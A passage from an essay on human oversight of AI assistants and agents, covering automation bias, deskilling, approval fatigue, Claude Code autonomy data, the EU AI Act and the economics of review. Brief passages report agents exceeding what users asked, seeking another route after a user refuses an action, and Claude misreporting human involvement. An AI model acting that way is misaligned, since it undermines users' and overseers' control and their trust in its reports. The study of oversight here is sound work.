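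The AI in this experiment was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, yet qualified people usually went along with its errors. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to hospitals, where AI products are wrong far less than 30% of the time and mistakes have consequences for patients. An AI that is rarely wrong may make people less watchful, as Bainbridge feared, so the bias could be larger or smaller in practice.

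An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain examined cases that included cancers the AI had missed. They found 71% of those cancers when they worked alone and 39% when they could see the AI's prompts. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen an unusually large number of difficult cases. A lawyer might similarly overlook a dangerous clause in a contract if an assistant highlights six less dangerous ones and leaves it unmarked.

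Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The course didn't fully protect them, but the trial had no group of untrained doctors to show how much it helped. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Some apparent deference to machines may be how people take advice when they are uncertain.

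AI assistance can still improve people's results. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. The AI also cut the reading workload by 44%. But in a trial where 50 doctors diagnosed complicated written cases, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

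Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how easily a person can check the output. A radiologist can look at the spot that the software has marked and decide within seconds whether it matters. A doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to do most of the work of making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results and also applies to contracts. A reviewer can quickly confirm that clause 14 has no cap on liability, but would need hours to confirm that the whole contract is acceptable.

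Coding agents have produced their own version of the problem, known as approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who were interviewed or surveyed reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than the practitioners' accounts, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% if the other 7% were the only bad requests.

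*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites older research that found people pay less attention to a warning each time it reappears. People also watch automation less closely when they are busy with something else, as an employee running several agents always is.

Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also had trouble with the last condition, being able to stop the system. Agents sometimes did more than practitioners had asked, while staying within the permissions they had been given. After a refusal, an agent typically looks for another way to finish the task. Suppose a lawyer refuses to let an agent email a supplier's finance director about a disputed discount because she doesn't want it raised with the supplier at all. The agent might still send the same question through the supplier's website.

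Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. One engineer described a similar loss of attention, using Karnofsky's example. The engineer had first used Google Maps only on unfamiliar routes, then on mostly familiar ones, and eventually on the daily commute, to "just trust that it considered all options". After a few years the engineer still drove the car but had stopped comparing routes. The engineer's use of Claude Code had followed the same course.

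### Whether using AI weakens the skill needed to check it

To catch an AI assistant's errors, a person has to be able to recognise them as well as pay attention. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers who learn something new with AI develop the ability to recognise errors in it. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and explaining the concepts involved.

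The group with AI scored 17% lower, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer in the AI group did worse than about 77% of the group without AI. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred (p = 0.010). The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

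How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns. Programmers who had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86% on the quiz. Those who handed over the tasks averaged 39%, and those who kept asking the AI to fix their bugs averaged 24% and were also the slowest. The AI group had only 26 people, or about four per pattern, and they chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the programmers who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

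The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last. It also tested how people learn a skill, whereas most professionals who use AI already have the skills to check its work. The best-known evidence that professionals can lose such skills comes from colonoscopy.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez appraises, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, when they were also using AI in other colonoscopies.

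That drop is worrying because any missed adenoma could become cancer. But the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have sent difficult cases to the rooms with AI, or concentrated less without any lasting loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before using the AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the figures at the same three stages were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After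 adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers found that the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after the AI than before it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both report an odds ratio, which is 1 if the odds of finding a growth stay the same and below 1 if they fall. The Polish estimate is 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), and the estimate for the experienced Norwegian doctors is 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss of skill, with an odds ratio of about 0.8, would fit both, although the studies counted different kinds of growth. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study of six doctors, points the other way. It reported that those who had trained with AI later did better.

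*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly reports that experiments have repeatedly shown people doing better work with AI, while their ability without it stays flat or declines, depending on how the tool interacts with them. The paper doesn't conclude that AI is eroding skills across the economy, because the companies with data on millions of users can see what people produce but not what they have learned.

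In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) argues from the records of 10,419 competitive programmers that output is a poor guide to learning. Two people can submit equally good work with AI even if only one of them could have done it alone. Yao linked the programmers' 2018–2025 practice records to supervised, in-person international contests that ban AI. The patterns suggest that people who use AI alongside practice are more likely to qualify for these contests than people who use it in place of practice. A law firm that wants to know whether its staff can still catch an AI's mistakes would have to test them without the AI.

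Anthropic's survey found that its staff still checked Claude's work closely in August 2025. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. Some worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to criticise its code. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a talented junior might have and only someone with experience would recognise as a problem. A year later, with better models, the company's engineers were getting material each week that would take 424 hours to read.

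Experienced engineers start as juniors, and junior staff fell from 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Hochstein points out that if the whole industry stopped hiring juniors, it would eventually have no seniors. Anthropic can recruit experienced engineers from other companies for now, but only while those companies keep training them. The decline in experience is slow, and a measure of how well today's staff supervise today's agents would not show it.

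### Who makes the decisions

People might keep control without following each step if they set the direction and can recognise a bad result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the important decisions in each session and classed them as planning, such as what to build and what counts as finished, or execution, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

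In one of the report's examples, a lawyer builds a program to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts. The lawyer decides which clauses every contract should have, and Claude decides how to search for them. This division of labour seems sensible, but a decision about how to search can settle a question that the lawyer would have considered important had it come up. For example, if Claude writes a program that reads Word files and skips scanned documents, the lawyer sees a clean report even though nobody has checked the oldest contracts, which are the most likely to be scans.

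Expertise seems to help people avoid this. Novices at the task reached success that the researchers could verify, for example through passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached verified success, and novices were several times as likely to give up without producing any code.

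The relevant expertise was knowledge of the subject, not of programming. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert in the report's sense if they know exactly which rules a program must enforce and notice when it handles the end of the month wrongly. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. People can apparently direct an agent fairly well without understanding its code.

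These results support the idea that people can supervise work they couldn't do themselves, but they partly result from the method. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and correcting Claude was one of the signs of expertise, so users who caught errors counted as experts partly because they caught them. Success meant that people got what they set out to get, with some evidence such as passing tests, so the lawyer with the unread scans would probably have counted as a success.

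Other research suggests that many people now use AI to do work they can't judge. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and about 37% described using AI for work previously out of their reach. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply a skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so the developer must judge it. That is hardest for someone who lacked the skill. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that developers find unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes take passing tests as proof that the code is right.

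Some failures are invisible to any individual user, even an expert. Hundreds of American hospitals used software to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that doctors could not have worked out these rates because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. An assistant that slightly weakened the liability clause in every contract could escape notice in the same way, since each change could look reasonable to the lawyer who accepted it. Somebody has to examine the results in bulk, even when users approve each one.

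### Stepping in less often, at better moments

Much of the evidence so far concerns people who check every item or are new to the AI. They may supervise differently with practice. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on auto-approve more often than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

Reviewing fewer changes by hand could give people more control over an AI assistant's work. A lawyer with an hour to review 300 changes to a contract has 12 seconds for each. If the lawyer could identify the ten that matter, each would get six minutes. Pilots and plant operators also supervise selectively, watching for signs of trouble instead of authorising each adjustment.

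An interruption shows that the user noticed something, but not how much they missed. An experienced user who interrupts an agent twice in an hour may have caught both of its mistakes or only two of twenty. *From Delegation to Action Approval* says researchers know little about whether developers who grant an agent more autonomy examine its actions more carefully. The people who have used coding agents longest are probably more skilled and interested than the average office worker who will use the next agents, so those workers may not develop the same habits.

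To find out, researchers could plant errors in an agent's work, as they did with the radiologists, and compare selective supervisors with people who approve every step. They would need to include rare and serious errors as well as ones that crash the program, since a developer who steps in whenever a test fails will do well on the crashes.

### Designing agents that people can follow

Unger and Narayanan think developers could make supervision much easier by building what they call white-box agents. Such an agent shows its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as it works, so that a person can correct it along the way. An agent editing a supplier contract, for example, might report that it used last year's playbook, assumed the parts were not safety-critical and could not find the supplier's insurance certificate. A lawyer who knew that the parts go into brakes would see the mistake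 at once, without reading the edited clauses. To build such agents, labs would first need records of how professionals reach their results. Programmers have made such records public, but people in law, medicine and many sciences have not.

Earlier work on explainable AI has exposed a weakness in this idea. Many systems add an explanation after reaching an answer, and Sánchez warns that a persuasive one may increase trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A white-box agent would have to show the assumptions that actually determined its work, and do so briefly. Anthropic's lawyers already have 390,000 words a week that they could read, and a full account of every intermediate step would add more.

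*Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* (2025) likewise proposes that users should be able to inspect and change an agent's process. RISE, a Swedish research institute, takes its model from strategy games, in which a player commands a large army without steering every soldier. The player sees the whole map and zooms in to give new orders where there is trouble. A similar interface could help an employee supervise twenty agents, as long as it flags the right problems.

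Unger and Narayanan also want agents that respond quickly enough for a back-and-forth conversation. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think about each question, they write, the conversation would turn into delegation. Thinking Machines Lab built its live model for much the same reason. A lawyer working with a fast agent could question one changed clause before the agent changed thirty others based on the same mistaken assumption.

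Unger and Narayanan present these as tentative directions for research, and they have yet to show that lawyers or programmers catch more errors with such agents. The nearest thing to a large trial is the Swedish mammography study, which supports the narrower design principle that an AI can improve the result and save time by pointing to something a trained person can check quickly. Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers offers a weaker hint that people learn more when they ask an assistant to explain its work. A proper trial of white-box agents would be fairly cheap by comparison. Researchers could plant the same errors in contracts for two equal groups of lawyers, then show one group the agent's assumptions and the other only its edits.

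### The European duty to make oversight possible

The European Union has written much of this into law, although the requirements don't apply yet. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

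These requirements come close to the conditions for meaningful control, but neither article specifies how much time an overseer should have for each decision or how many systems one person may oversee. A company could appoint a competent, trained and fully authorised person and then send them 300 decisions a morning. Awareness of automation bias is also only a modest protection, since doctors with 20 hours of training on AI still followed its mistakes.

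An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Most coding agents and contract assistants will probably never be subject to these duties, because the law defines high risk by what a system is used for, not by how much it does alone. A hiring assistant that only ranks applicants can therefore count as high-risk even if an agent that rewrites a company's accounting software does not.

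When the duty does apply, inspectors will need a way to tell real oversight from a person who only clicks "approve". Sánchez proposes two measures for hospitals that would also work elsewhere: how often people override the AI, and how well they perform in regular tests without it. An override rate near zero is hard to interpret by itself, since the AI may rarely be wrong, but it would be alarming if the doctors had also started failing the tests.

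## Does commercial pressure turn assistants into agents?

The AI Act will require some companies to put competent people in charge of their AI systems, which means paying for those people's time. Gwern expected this kind of economic pressure to turn tools into agents. If that happens, a lab that set out to augment workers could end up selling much the same agents as its rivals, and its original choice would be a poor predictor of its later risk.

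### When review stops paying for itself

The earlier example of a $50 contract review assumed that the lawyer catches every serious error. A short formula also covers reviewers who miss some. The formula and its figures are an illustration, not an estimate. A company that only wants to save money keeps its reviewer as long as:

d × p × L > c

Here p is the AI's error rate, d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, L is what the company loses when an error gets through, and c is the cost of one review. Suppose it costs $5 to review a supplier contract, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the company $1,000. If the AI makes an error in 2% of contracts, review prevents an average of $12 in losses per contract, so it is worth the $5. If a better model makes an error in only 0.5% of contracts, review prevents an average of $3 in losses, and the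 company is better off without it.

Now suppose each error costs society as a whole $5,000, because most of the harm falls on people outside the company, such as drivers whose brakes fail. Even at the lower error rate, review is worth $15 per contract to society. The company drops its reviewer once the error rate falls below about 0.83%, but review remains worth its cost to society until the rate falls below about 0.17%. A government could close this gap by making the company pay for all the harm it causes, as long as the company has enough money and somebody can trace the accident back to the contract.

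A tired reviewer also makes review look like a waste of money. If the lawyer starts approving contracts without reading them carefully and catches only 20% of errors, review at the original 2% error rate saves $4, less than it costs. The company might conclude that approval is pointless when the problem is how it organised the approval. An AI checker can have a similar effect. If it catches 80% of errors for a few cents, only 0.4% of contracts reach the lawyer with an error, and the lawyer's review saves $2.40. That assumes the lawyer still catches 60% of the remaining errors. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on whether the AI checker misses the same errors as people do.

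Under the formula, some review could still be worthwhile. A company that trusts an AI with routine orders may next give it contracts where an error costs $20,000, and at an error rate of 0.5%, reviewing each contract would be worth the cost. People would probably stop checking for cheap mistakes and concentrate on expensive ones, while the AI does more and more work between checks.

Delay can add to the cost of review only if the business needs its agents to be busy. Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues, in their study of Anthropic, don't discuss whether the company needs its agents to be busy.

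Labs that charge by the token have their own reason to encourage delegation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the kinds of work people delegate most also tend to use the most tokens (a correlation of 0.68). A typical conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. At a per-token price, the app would therefore earn the lab more than 15 times as much as the explanation. A flat monthly subscription reverses this incentive, because heavy delegation raises the lab's costs without raising the price.

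### Delegation in chat rose and then fell back

If cheaper and better AI leads people to delegate, usage data should show it. Since early 2025, Anthropic has published such data in its Economic Index, which sorts conversations into five patterns, two of which count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a contract, with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user hands over a task and then sends corrections. The other three patterns, which count as augmentation, are working through a draft with Claude, asking it to check one's own work, and asking it for an explanation.

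These patterns measure control only loosely. A lawyer who sends back four corrections to a translated contract counts as automating, while one who asks what an indemnity is and believes a wrong answer counts as augmented.

| When people used Claude | Augmentation in chat | Automation in chat | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57% (later restated as 56%) | 43% (later restated as 41%) | 27% |
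| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |
| February 2026 | Slightly higher than in November | Unknown | Unknown |

The first row comes from an analysis of more than four million prompts, which HR Dive summarised as showing that workers used AI slightly more for augmentation than for automation. By August, automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) offered two explanations in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Better models may produce what the user wants at the first attempt, or users may have learned what they can safely hand over. Either would fit the formula, since people stop checking when they expect fewer errors.

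The shift partly reversed within three months. The January 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* suggests that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Product changes can apparently increase augmentation as well as automation. Anthropic still thought the underlying trend was toward automation, because automation's share was higher in November than at the start of 2025. But augmentation in the chat data rose slightly again in February.

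Automation was far more common when companies connected their own software to Claude through its API (application programming interface). Appel and colleagues classified 77% of API use in August 2025 as automation. This is to be expected, because a program that sends Claude 10,000 invoices overnight runs with nobody there to discuss them. Automation still dominated the API in November, but the March 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that it had fallen sharply by February.

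Work moving between products may explain part of this. Between August and February, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chat and rose by 14% in the API, where Claude Code had become a large part of the traffic. This makes the chat figures hard to interpret. If people bring 100 jobs to the chatbot and delegate 50, and 20 of the delegated jobs then move to Claude Code, the delegated share in chat falls to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, even though people still delegate 50 of the 100 jobs overall.

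According to the March edition, the coding tasks that moved out of chat were collaborative work that became more automated. If so, a task disappears from the chat figures just when someone starts to delegate it. Neither the chat series nor the API series can show whether people delegate more overall.

The mix of users was changing too. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chat conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. On a separate measure in the same data, chat users were also giving Claude more autonomy, even though a larger share of their conversations counted as augmentation.

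Anthropic has also changed how it measures use. Claude sorts the conversations, and when Appel and colleagues reran the August data with an older Claude model, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the fall in automation between August and November. For the June 2026 report, Anthropic changed its sampling and combined chat with Cowork, a product that can carry out long tasks, so its newer figures don't continue the old series.

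### The same model in a different product

The June report offers a better test of what makes people delegate. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy, meaning how far it made its own decisions, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and compared people who got the same kind of result from different products. In 26 of 31 categories of result, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. The average gap was 0.37 points, and for short programs it was 0.53.

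About a third of the average gap arose because people used Claude Code for different kinds of work, and the rest because they delegated more to it even for the same kind of work. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

People also use stronger models more often in Claude Code, which could have explained the difference. Opus, Anthropic's most capable model class at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of the other conversations. But when Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a cheaper class, the gap was still 0.26 points. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model.

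This supports the hope that labs can choose augmentation, because it suggests that a lab could make a powerful model and still design a product that keeps people involved. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had assigned users to products at random. Someone who wants to think through an argument probably opens the chatbot, while someone who wants a finished post quickly may open Claude Code. The gap of 0.37 points is also less than a tenth of the scale's range, and nobody has shown what a gap that size means for the number of errors people miss.

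The report contains some evidence that people stay involved where mistakes are likely to be expensive. Anthropic matched conversations to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. In the best-paid work, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. The formula would predict the extra turns if an error in a marketing manager's budget costs more than one in a clerk's form. But highly paid tasks may simply take longer to explain.

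### How much freedom users give Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. It measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

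The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when Anthropic released a new model. The researchers inferred that users were learning to trust the product and bringing it more ambitious work, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, delegation could keep growing even without better models. But the longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holidays to more tightly defined work.

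Users also changed Claude Code's default setting, which asks them to approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%.

The researchers interpret the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but they counted interruptions per turn, and experienced users may have longer turns. Suppose a beginner interrupts 5% of turns that last one minute each, while an expert interrupts 9% of turns that last three minutes. The beginner interrupts once every 20 minutes of the agent's work, and the expert once every 33 minutes. Users also interrupt for different reasons. They gave missing information or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they stopped Claude because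 it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

In the chatbot, by contrast, people who had joined at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks and more likely to work through them with Claude, according to the March edition of the Economic Index. Their conversations were also more successful, by about four percentage points after adjusting for differences in task, model and country. Perhaps people who delegated everything to the chatbot got poor results and left, or moved to Claude Code. Familiarity with AI doesn't by itself lead people to supervise it less. It seems to matter whether the product makes it easy to do so.

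The change is clearest among Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An earlier Anthropic study found that the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input had risen from about 10 to about 20 in six months. The formula predicts this when errors become rarer, although the staff had other reasons to adopt their employer's product.

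The time it takes to check an assistant's work seems to matter as well as the error rate. Among 998,481 actions that Claude took through the API, people had some involvement in 87% of those that belonged to the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of those that belonged to complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex work offers more opportunities for error, but approving 200 steps at 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes, and few people will do that. Claude partly compensated by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

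Most of these actions had low stakes. Nearly half were in software engineering, where people can test the result and usually undo it. Only 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 actions, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The researchers could not see what happened outside Anthropic's systems, so some apparently unsupervised actions may have had a human check later, and some of the riskiest were probably tests. Claude also sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true supervision figures are probably lower.

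Anthropic's researchers argue that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because approvals would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The evidence on approval fatigue supports them. But Anthropic sells the agent that such a rule would slow down, and its study did not test whether people who only monitor catch more harmful errors than people who approve each step.

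### From grey text to finished code

GitHub Copilot has gone from suggesting code to acting as an agent, under the same name. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot in 2021. The tool suggested the next few lines of a program, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them. In 2023 GitHub added a chat window for questions about the code. In February 2025 it previewed an agent mode, which could edit several files, run commands and try to fix its own errors.

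Three months later, GitHub introduced a coding agent to which a programmer can assign a task as if to a colleague. The agent works in the background and returns a pull request, a set of proposed changes for people to review. In Feng and colleagues' terms, a programmer using the original Copilot was an operator, while one using the coding agent is closer to an approver. A single decision by the programmer, which usually covered a few lines of code in 2021, can now cover hundreds.

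GitHub kept its assistant when it added an autonomous agent. Programmers can still accept suggestions line by line, and companies can still require a person to approve a pull request before it becomes part of their software. Customers can therefore decide how much autonomy to use.

Anthropic's products developed in a similar way, but faster. Claude began as a chatbot in 2023, and Anthropic added web search in March 2025 and a research mode the following month. In mid-2025, most people still used Claude by chatting with it. A year later, it could work for hours in Claude Code or Cowork.

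Customers clearly want agents. According to an Anthropic study of coding expertise, the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with it, and the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%, so demand doesn't seem to be rising everywhere. Large companies may have more repetitive work to hand over, or more money to spend on making agents reliable.

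Microsoft has changed its language as well as its products. Its main AI product is called Copilot, a name that suggests assisting a person, but in its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) Microsoft asks what human work looks like if people are "no longer doing the work that agents take on". The report describes the result as "expanded human agency", so Microsoft evidently sees no conflict between delegating work and augmenting people.

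It is harder to show that commercial pressure caused these changes. The models of 2021 couldn't complete a whole programming task, so GitHub may have sold whatever worked at each stage. Separating the two explanations would require a company that could build an agent, chose not to, and then either kept or lost its customers. The augmentation labs should eventually provide such cases. Investors put $480 million into Humans& without seeing a product, so at least some of them expect people to pay for collaboration. But Thinking Machines Lab was advertising long autonomous work within six months of previewing its live conversation model. Commercial pressure could explain this, or the lab may always have regarded autonomy as part of its mission.

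### Companies that want more output

The strongest evidence that companies are not simply trying to remove people comes from interviews with those companies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, in which interviewees described few layoffs. The participants included manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms and trucking companies, according to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026).

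Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) reports that, among uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and nine had cut back on outsourcing, but only two had eliminated jobs and dismissed the people in them. Wilmers and colleagues found a similar emphasis on output at Anthropic itself, which closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as agents spread.

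These findings are stronger evidence against the idea that companies buy AI mainly to replace staff than against the idea that AI is gaining autonomy. Suppose a company uses AI to handle twice as many supplier contracts with the same four lawyers. Nobody has lost a job, but each lawyer has half as much time per contract and more pressure to approve it without reading, so the company can lose control of its output as it expands.

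Many employees were also automating work on their own initiative. According to Faisal, 80% of the about 100 programs that staff had built with AI and the researchers could categorise automated tasks people used to do by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing up missing documents. Some of these employees had no programming experience. Huxiu describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who made a program to monitor filtration rates and learned only from Claude that it was written in a language called Python.

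Some employees kept their automation secret. One executive discovered that staff didn't want to admit AI was saving them ten hours a week, because they hoped to spend that time walking their dogs. Their secrecy makes sense when so few of the benefits go to employees. But it also makes oversight harder, because a company can't check an automated process it doesn't know about.

The interviews suggest that losses fall on coworkers as well as on people outside the company. Employees at some workplaces called the long AI-written documents they send each other "Claude grenades". In one company, an enthusiastic user sent the IT team seven pages of generated instructions. The recipient may spend 15 minutes working out the meaning of a document that took the sender a few seconds. In terms of the formula, the sender skips a worthwhile review because a colleague bears the loss. At another company, the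 chief investment officer happened to check an AI-generated financial forecast and found that it depended on outdated assumptions, which the person who made it evidently hadn't checked.

Companies that got the most from AI often reorganised jobs around it, and some moved people into checking work. Faisal reports that they reassigned staff to tasks AI could not do well enough, including code review and strategic decisions. At one law firm, junior lawyers review AI-written first drafts with senior colleagues, so that the juniors still learn to judge a document. Keeping human reviewers fits the formula here, since a law firm bears much of the loss when its documents are wrong.

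Human code review may not last, however. The outlet that published Faisal's article reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had launched Claude Ship, which lets agents review, fix and approve code changes. A company that moved its programmers into reviewing code because agents were writing it can now buy an agent to do the reviewing too.

The researchers chose the 58 companies for variety, not to represent the whole economy. All were Anthropic customers, so the study leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave up, which might be the best source of evidence on what happens when nobody checks the output.

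### What other surveys add

Surveys by other organisations found broadly similar effects on employment. More than 90% of the senior executives surveyed in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* said AI had not affected how many people they employed over the past three years. They expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, and about two-thirds of that reduction to come from slower hiring.

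The largest employers may be different. Gallup asked American workers at organisations with at least 10,000 employees whether their workforce was growing or shrinking. At organisations that had adopted AI, 33% of workers reported reductions and 30% reported growth, compared with 23% and 36% at those that hadn't. AI may not be the cause, since technology companies adopted it early and many of them were cutting staff for other reasons.

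None of these surveys covered how often people check what AI does. The best public data on that still come from Anthropic, whose customers are unusual. In its June survey, about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so they can safely delegate more than a lawyer whose mistakes may stay hidden for years. OpenAI and Google have many users who may behave differently. A similar study of Copilot would be especially useful, because its users could choose between line-by-line suggestions and an agent within the same product.

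### Companies that brought people back

Some companies automated too much of their customer service and later restored human jobs. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 customer service jobs in 2025 after introducing an AI system to answer calls. It reversed the decision in August, after the workers' union said call volumes were rising.

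Other companies have kept their cuts. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 after AI agents began handling customer conversations, according to CFO Dive. Salesforce also sells such agents, so it has a reason to present the change as a success.

Klarna and the Australian bank restored staff who could take over when the AI failed, but did not go back to having a person approve each answer. These staff can give customers a remedy after an error but don't prevent the error. Even so, both cases show that commercial pressure can favour people when a company has underestimated its own losses. Unhappy customers complain, call queues grow, and managers notice within months. A company that stops reviewing its brake contracts gets no such warning. If a weakened clause allows a supplier to skip an inspection and the brakes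 fail three years later, the managers who saved $5 per contract may never learn that the clause led to the failure.

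## What harm have assistants done, and what harm have agents done?

If a weakened contract clause leads to faulty brakes, the last action before the harm may have been a lawyer accepting an AI's edit or an agent signing the contract by itself. Real cases divide in the same way, with a person acting on words an AI system produced in some and the system itself acting in others. A useful question for each case is whether the harm would still have happened if a person had approved every step.

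### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

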